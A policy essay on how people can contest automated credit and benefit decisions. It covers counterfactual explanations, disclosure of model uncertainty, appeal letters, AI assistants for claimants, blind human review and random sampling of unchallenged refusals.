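A *counterfactual explanation* states a change that would have led to a different decision, such as an income £5,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that these explanations would help people contest decisions, and that organisations could provide them without revealing how their systems work.

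Huang and Grote are more doubtful in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They point out that useful advice concerns things people can change, while evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't. The Finnish borrower would have got credit if his mother tongue had been Swedish, which is useless as advice but is what he needed to know to challenge the refusal. A lender that mentions only changes an applicant could make will therefore leave out some of the best evidence for contesting its decision.

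Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, and a lender can choose the least embarrassing one. The lender may also have to check combinations of characteristics. A Black woman might find that neither being white nor being a man would have changed the decision on its own, but that a white man with the same application would have succeeded. With three characteristics, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to check, and with five there are 31.

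Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find factual errors. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the letter says that a lower ratio would have been enough, she can work out that the bank's figure is wrong. If it says that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may spend a year saving money she didn't need. The bank could instead show her the figures it used.

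Freiesleben, Meding and König take the criticism further in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This looks absurd and may mean that the model is inaccurate for people like her, but its decision about her could still be correct. They prove that even when people's intuitions are correct, a conflict between those intuitions and the usual kinds of explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases.

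An applicant's evidence is stronger if it should persuade the lender by the lender's own standards. She might show that the lender used wrong information and would have approved her with the right information. She might provide a relevant fact that the system never considered. Or she might learn that other, equally good models would have accepted her.

These arguments concern what would justify reversing a decision. An applicant may need less evidence to get a review. Huang and Grote require only enough to show a serious possibility of error. Lyons and colleagues similarly ask whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest a decision is also enough for the review itself. A first letter should let the applicant see whether there is something to look into, but it doesn't have to prove her case.

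Even an explanation that names the factors behind a decision can hide discrimination. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people detect bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy, as a postcode can be for race. In both cases, they made people more likely to go along with the biased decisions. But the participants were making decisions with an AI's help, and people whom an AI has refused might be more suspicious.

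Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people also need to know why an organisation built a system and chose to use it. With that information, the Finnish borrower could have asked why mother tongue counted at all. It would help most with objections to a norm, but is probably too long for a letter about one refusal.

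Both 2026 papers recommend letting people test how changes to their details would affect the decision. The Finnish borrower could have entered Swedish as his mother tongue and seen the refusal become an approval. Lenders would have to limit the number of attempts, because enough answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Applicants might not know what to try, so Huang and Grote suggest having a case worker help them. In principle, such a tool should do well by the standard for judging notices, since people with no grounds for a challenge would usually find none. But neither paper tests it on applicants.

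### Saying how sure the system was

Freiesleben and colleagues also want lenders to disclose how much equally good models disagree about an applicant. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that predict repayment about equally well, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would accept her. Whether she should be accepted or refused, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

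The 30% is the chance before anyone sees what the chosen model decides, so the applicant can't conclude that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. But the disagreement is a good reason for a second look. Unlike a general warning, it also varies by applicant, so it could encourage challenges mainly in cases where the lender has least reason to be sure.

Reporting high agreement among models could discourage some of the people with the best cases from contesting a decision. If an agency has recorded a stranger's car as part of a claimant's household, all 100 models may find her ineligible because they all use the same wrong record. A letter reporting this agreement would make the wrong decision look certain. Freiesleben and colleagues' calculation assumes that the data are correct, so a notice shouldn't give a confidence figure without showing the data behind it.

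Researchers could adapt the AI advice experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) to test whether admitting doubt leads people to challenge the refusals that are wrong. In the experiment, participants check factual claims with help from an AI whose verdicts are sometimes wrong and whose stated certainty is either high or low. They can use the verdict or do more research. Neither Belton and colleagues nor Choi and Chao varied the AI's stated certainty.

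### Success rates and labels

An agency could also print the share of past challenges that succeeded. This might encourage people who assume that appeals are hopeless, but readers could mistake it for the share of all refusals that are wrong. In the invented example, with the present letter, 21% of challenges succeed and 5% of all refusals are wrong.

Success rates for particular grounds would probably work better. If a letter says that people who prove a car isn't theirs nearly always win, it encourages those with proof to appeal and gives others little reason to. None of the notice trials described here tested either kind of success rate.

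Choi and Chao didn't test the word "objective" either. They compared an AI with a manager and with an AI that came with a warning, but not an ordinary notice with one that called the system objective. The label would pass the test only if it reassured people who were rightly refused more than people who were wrongly refused, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. It gives readers nothing to check, and an organisation could sincerely apply it to a system like Svea Ekonomi's.

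Saying who made the decision is more useful because some legal rights depend on it, but many readers may not take it in. The FCA notices said that the algorithm helped staff find risky applications and didn't make decisions on its own. Only 46% of people who saw the list of available data later chose the correct description of the algorithm's role, compared with about 34% of those who saw the rule.

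Engadget's *Facebook is notifying some users whose posts were removed by automation* reports that Facebook began testing a similar label on real decisions, telling some users whether technology or a human reviewer had removed their post. To judge the label by the standard used here, Facebook would need to compare appeals and successful appeals between users who saw it and users who didn't.

### What this means for a letter

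For a case like Bismillah Bee's, a better letter might read: "We refused your food card because our records show that your husband owns this car. If he doesn't, send us a copy of the registration by 30 June. You can also appeal if we have missed something else about your household." The letter would include the car's registration number and explain where to send the appeal. If her husband did own the car, she would learn that she probably had no case on that point, and if not, she would know what to prove.

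*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that an AI system could give claimants this kind of help, including telling them what further evidence would strengthen their case. The system would have to avoid giving legal advice about whether to appeal, which is hard to distinguish from general information. A letter can avoid most of this problem by stating the facts used in the decision and the steps for disputing them.

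The same approach would have helped the Finnish borrower only if the company had told him that his age, sex, address and mother tongue had affected his credit score, along with his financial data. "Your credit score was too low" would have been true and specific, but he could have done little with it.

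## How a review procedure should be built

If Bismillah Bee gets the letter that names the car and decides to challenge it, somebody has to receive her evidence, examine it properly, correct the result and tell her while the answer can still help. Studies of review procedures also mostly measure preferences and perceived fairness rather than appeals filed or errors corrected, so some of the choices below are based on mistakes reviewers make in other settings.

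### Getting the case in

The simplest way to challenge a decision is to correct the information behind it. In the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller suggest letting people check the information a system has used and correct or dispute it, which might leave fewer decisions to contest afterwards. Bee's form could show the car's registration number and ask whether her husband owns it. If she ticks "no", a clerk can look up the owner, so she doesn't have to find the proof herself. Robodebt, by contrast, made people search for old payslips.

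If the agency fills in a form in advance, someone in a hurry may sign it without noticing a mistake. Asking about each important fact separately would help. The form also needs a blank space for unusual circumstances, which rarely have their own box.

Some people will struggle with any form. Lyons, Velloso and Miller point out that people differ in their capacity to contest decisions, so the process should be accessible and shouldn't be the only safeguard. An adviser can fill in the paperwork and also spot patterns that no single claimant could see. For example, someone at a legal aid office who sees fifty refusals from one agency may notice that twenty contain the same odd figure. But there are never enough advisers, which is why AI assistants are attractive.

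### An AI assistant for claimants

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that the AI system that explains a refusal should also guide the claimant through an appeal, including the deadlines and procedural steps. In its example, a disability claimant learns that her medical evidence didn't rule out sedentary work. She also learns which jobs the agency's expert thought she could still do and what she would have to prove to win. People who can pay a lawyer already get this kind of guidance.

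The assistant could give bad advice. Language models sometimes generate false information, and a claimant who relies on a false deadline may lose a sound case. Agencies can reduce this risk by inserting deadlines and addresses from fixed text, so that the model never generates them. Errors about the substance of a case are harder to prevent. An assistant that draws on the agency's records would repeat the error that Bee's household owns a car.

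An automated explanation could also discourage appeals. The article calls for safeguards against explanations designed to do this, but an agency could produce them unintentionally. If it tries several versions of a letter and keeps the one that creates the least work for its staff, it will tend to pick one that discourages appeals. The article responds that officials can also write misleading explanations, and that courts can't easily see how an official really reasoned. That is fair, but a misleading phrase in an automated letter reaches every claimant rather than one at a time.

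For public comments on new regulations, the article proposes using AI to help people recognise when they have no relevant objection. Similar advice from the assistant would spare a claimant the trouble of a hopeless appeal. But if the assistant wrongly tells her that she has no case, two apparently impartial machines will have supported the refusal, and she will be even less likely to ask a person.

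An agency could test an assistant on old refusals that experts have since judged right or wrong. By the standard for judging notices, the assistant does well if it encourages 60 of 100 claimants with good cases to appeal, but only 10 of 100 with bad ones. If it encourages 60 of each, it creates more work without improving the mix of cases that are appealed. It would be safer for a legal aid organisation to run the assistant, or at least the test, because the agency saves money when people give up.

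### What the review reconsiders

Once the appeal arrives, the agency can reassess the case with new information or have someone make a new decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared these options in an online experiment. Their 267 participants read that a bank had used an automated system to refuse a loan to someone called Kim. In one version, Kim couldn't contest the refusal. In another, Kim could object and supply more information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the last, Kim could ask a different person to make a new decision from the original information.

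Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer than having no appeal. The difference in perceived fairness between them was not significant, although they would correct quite different mistakes.

| What went wrong | Same system, new information | Different person, original information |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a stranger's car | Corrected if the applicant can prove it | Probably missed |
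| The file lacks an important fact | Corrected if the system can use the fact | Missed |
| The system ignored a fact in the file | Probably missed | Probably corrected |
| The rule counts mother tongue | Missed | Corrected only if the reviewer may depart from the rule |

Fairness ratings give a bank little basis for choosing between letting applicants add information and having a new person decide. It would do better to combine the two, so that the new person decides after applicants have added information.

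Yurrita and colleagues also varied whether the bank explained how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. The appeal improved fairness ratings about as much without this explanation as with it. Kim would find an unexplained refusal much harder to contest, but participants seem to have valued the offer of an appeal whether or not Kim could make good use of it.

Much of the improvement came from a question about whether decisions could be corrected, which is close to asking whether there was an appeal. Even with an appeal, participants thought Kim had little voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed well below zero.

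Perhaps people wanted to argue about something that neither review covered. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused loan. Of these, 28 mentioned the factors the bank used or the weight it gave them, and 10 objected to the use of AI. A reviewer who has to apply the bank's existing rules can only tell these people that the rules were followed. An agency should at least pass such objections to whoever can change the rules.

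### Who decides, and how quickly

People generally say they want a human to review an algorithm's decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because a human seems easier to influence, which gives people more control over the result. In the paper's online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

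That motive should worry an overseer a little. Responding to good arguments helps a reviewer correct errors, but a reviewer swayed by charm or persistence will correct them for the people who have those traits. The applicant in Claudy and colleagues' research who complained that a machine ignored "my charm" would presumably prefer a reviewer who could be charmed.

How a review works may matter more to people than who conducts it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* reports that rejected borrowers in *What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out. In the job seeker study, participants cared more about human involvement than about any safeguard, but they were choosing who would make the original decision.

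What the human is allowed to do also seems to matter. In some versions of the loan experiment, a bank employee checked applications when the system was unsure. This made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave the human a larger role in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 223 people about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's verdict alone triggered a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's output and made the decision.

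Participants thought the civil servant with AI was more competent and benevolent than the AI alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 for the civil servant with AI, so people didn't see even the human as especially kind. Those who thought the decision-maker competent and honest also thought the process fairer. Benevolence added nothing significant once competence and honesty were taken into account, which suggests that an agency would gain more from showing that its reviewers are competent than from making its letters friendlier.

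The two experiments may have produced different results because the bank employee only supervised, while the civil servant had the final say. This is a guess, since the experiments also measured different things. Both looked at the person involved in the original decision, not the reviewer of an appeal, but the same reasoning would favour giving that reviewer real authority. Participants in the rental study never learned whether the civil servant corrected any of the AI's mistakes, so their trust was based only on a description of the job.

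People also want things from a reviewer that are hard to deliver together. In written comments on the loan experiment, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, and 47 mentioned the speed of a process without it. Some wanted to discuss the case with a person who could make allowances, while others liked a standard procedure that kept human prejudice out. In an unplanned analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that adding the bank employee slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias. The belief that machines are impartial can therefore lower people's opinion of the human reviewer they say they want. Lyons and colleagues also list bias as a drawback of human review, along with time, cost and the difficulty of handling many cases.

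An agency can ease the conflict over speed by handling simple corrections separately from harder disputes. A clerk can correct a wrong car record in a day, while a dispute about whether somebody is fit for work needs a proper conversation. Suspending the decision during the review also helps. American cardholders don't have to pay a disputed charge while the bank investigates, so a slow investigation does them less harm. An employer can't suspend a hiring decision for long, because it needs to fill the job.

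Independent review also usually takes longer. At a minimum, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or have targets for upholding refusals. Automatically sending rejected appeals to an outside body makes the review more independent and spares the applicant another form. Private Medicare plans, which are subject to this automatic outside review, reverse a larger share of appealed denials than comparable insurers that are not, though other differences between the insurers could explain part of the gap.

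### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may repeat it. The Greek teachers left much of an easily spotted marking error uncorrected, and automation bias can make a machine's error even harder to correct. This does extra harm on appeal because the applicant believes that somebody has checked the decision independently.

In a *blind review*, the reviewer reaches a decision before seeing the machine's recommendation, score or reasons. This prevents the reviewer from copying the machine's answer, but it also prevents them from using anything the machine got right.

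| | Good cases upheld | Bad cases upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the machine's answer | 50 | 20 |
| Blind review | 70 | 60 |

In this invented example, blind review corrects 20 more wrong refusals but introduces 40 more wrong approvals. That might be worthwhile for a food card but too risky for a large loan. Review can add errors in practice too. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites research in which people who intervened in automated decisions made them less accurate.

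Hiding the machine's decision from the reviewer is also hard, because only refused applicants appeal and the reviewer can guess the result. The agency could mix some approved applications in with the appeals and have a colleague of the reviewer first remove any mention of the result from the appellants' evidence. Reviewers would then have to judge each file on its merits.

Even perfect blinding does not correct errors in the file. If the reviewer sees the same vehicle record as the machine did, Bee will lose again, and the agency may treat the second decision as confirmation of the first. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a reviewer should rely at all on the information the algorithm used. The reviewer should not rely on it for disputed facts, at least until somebody has checked them against another source.

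A sensible procedure would have the reviewer decide from the corrected file without seeing the machine's answer, and only then read the machine's reasons and the appellant's full argument. The reviewer could still change the decision but would have to explain why in writing. Reviewers would still get some benefit from the machine's output, and the record would show how often they changed a decision because of it.

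Written reasons would also give the appellant or a court something to examine. But the agency should require them for every outcome. If reviewers have to write a page to reverse a refusal and only click a button to confirm one, they will confirm too many. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people flagged fewer wrong figures when each flag took more work. Reviewers should also write their own reasons, because an AI system can produce a persuasive paragraph for a decision that nobody has thought about.

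Agencies could test whether blind review works by randomly assigning appeals to blind or ordinary review and having experts check a sample from each group. Asking appellants how fair the review felt would not be enough, since they can't see whether the reviewer copied the AI's answer.

### Checking decisions that nobody challenged

Even a good review procedure only examines the cases people bring to it, so an agency also needs to re-examine some refusals that nobody disputed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that agencies could estimate the error rates of mass decision-making by sampling as well as from appeals. The two estimates would often be very different.

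Suppose again that an agency refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. It refuses 200 of the 500 because of a wrong record and the other 300 because its software weighs the facts badly. People can recognise a wrong record, so they challenge those refusals more often. 200 people appeal, and 40 win. The agency then has experts re-examine a random 400 of the 9,800 unchallenged refusals.

| Cause of the wrong refusal | Wrong refusals | Found through appeals | Expected in the random sample |
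|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | 200 | 36 | 7 |
| Facts weighed badly | 300 | 4 | 12 |

The sample points to the software as the problem. From appeals alone, the agency would conclude that nine in ten errors come from bad records, and would spend its money on cleaning up the data. About 19 in 400 unchallenged refusals in the sample were wrong, which suggests roughly 460 unreported errors among all 9,800, give or take about 200.

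The experts can only find errors in the records if they look beyond the file. Someone who re-reads Bee's application will see a car listed and agree with the refusal. So for part of the sample, the agency has to phone people or check their details elsewhere. It must also keep a separate count of the people it can't reach, and not assume that their refusals were correct.

Appeals are still needed alongside sampling, because a random sample easily misses rare errors. In the example, if one wrong record affects five people, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them successfully challenges it, but only a 16% chance that the sample includes one who didn't. If a hidden software fault affects 50 people, sampling does better, with about an 87% chance of picking up an unchallenged case, compared with about a 49% chance of a successful challenge. These figures assume that people act independently,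 so a newspaper story or an active claimants' group would make a successful challenge more likely.

The sample should also include some approvals. To notice that mother tongue had counted against the Finnish borrower, a reviewer would have needed to see that a Swedish speaker with the same clean record was approved.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* notes that when a check reveals a fault in shared software, correcting it improves every later decision the system makes, whereas reversing one official's decision may not change how that official or thousands of colleagues decide later cases. But the correction doesn't help people the system has already refused. The agency should search its old cases for the same fault and reopen those affected, because anyone who accepted the refusal as correct won't know to ask for a review.
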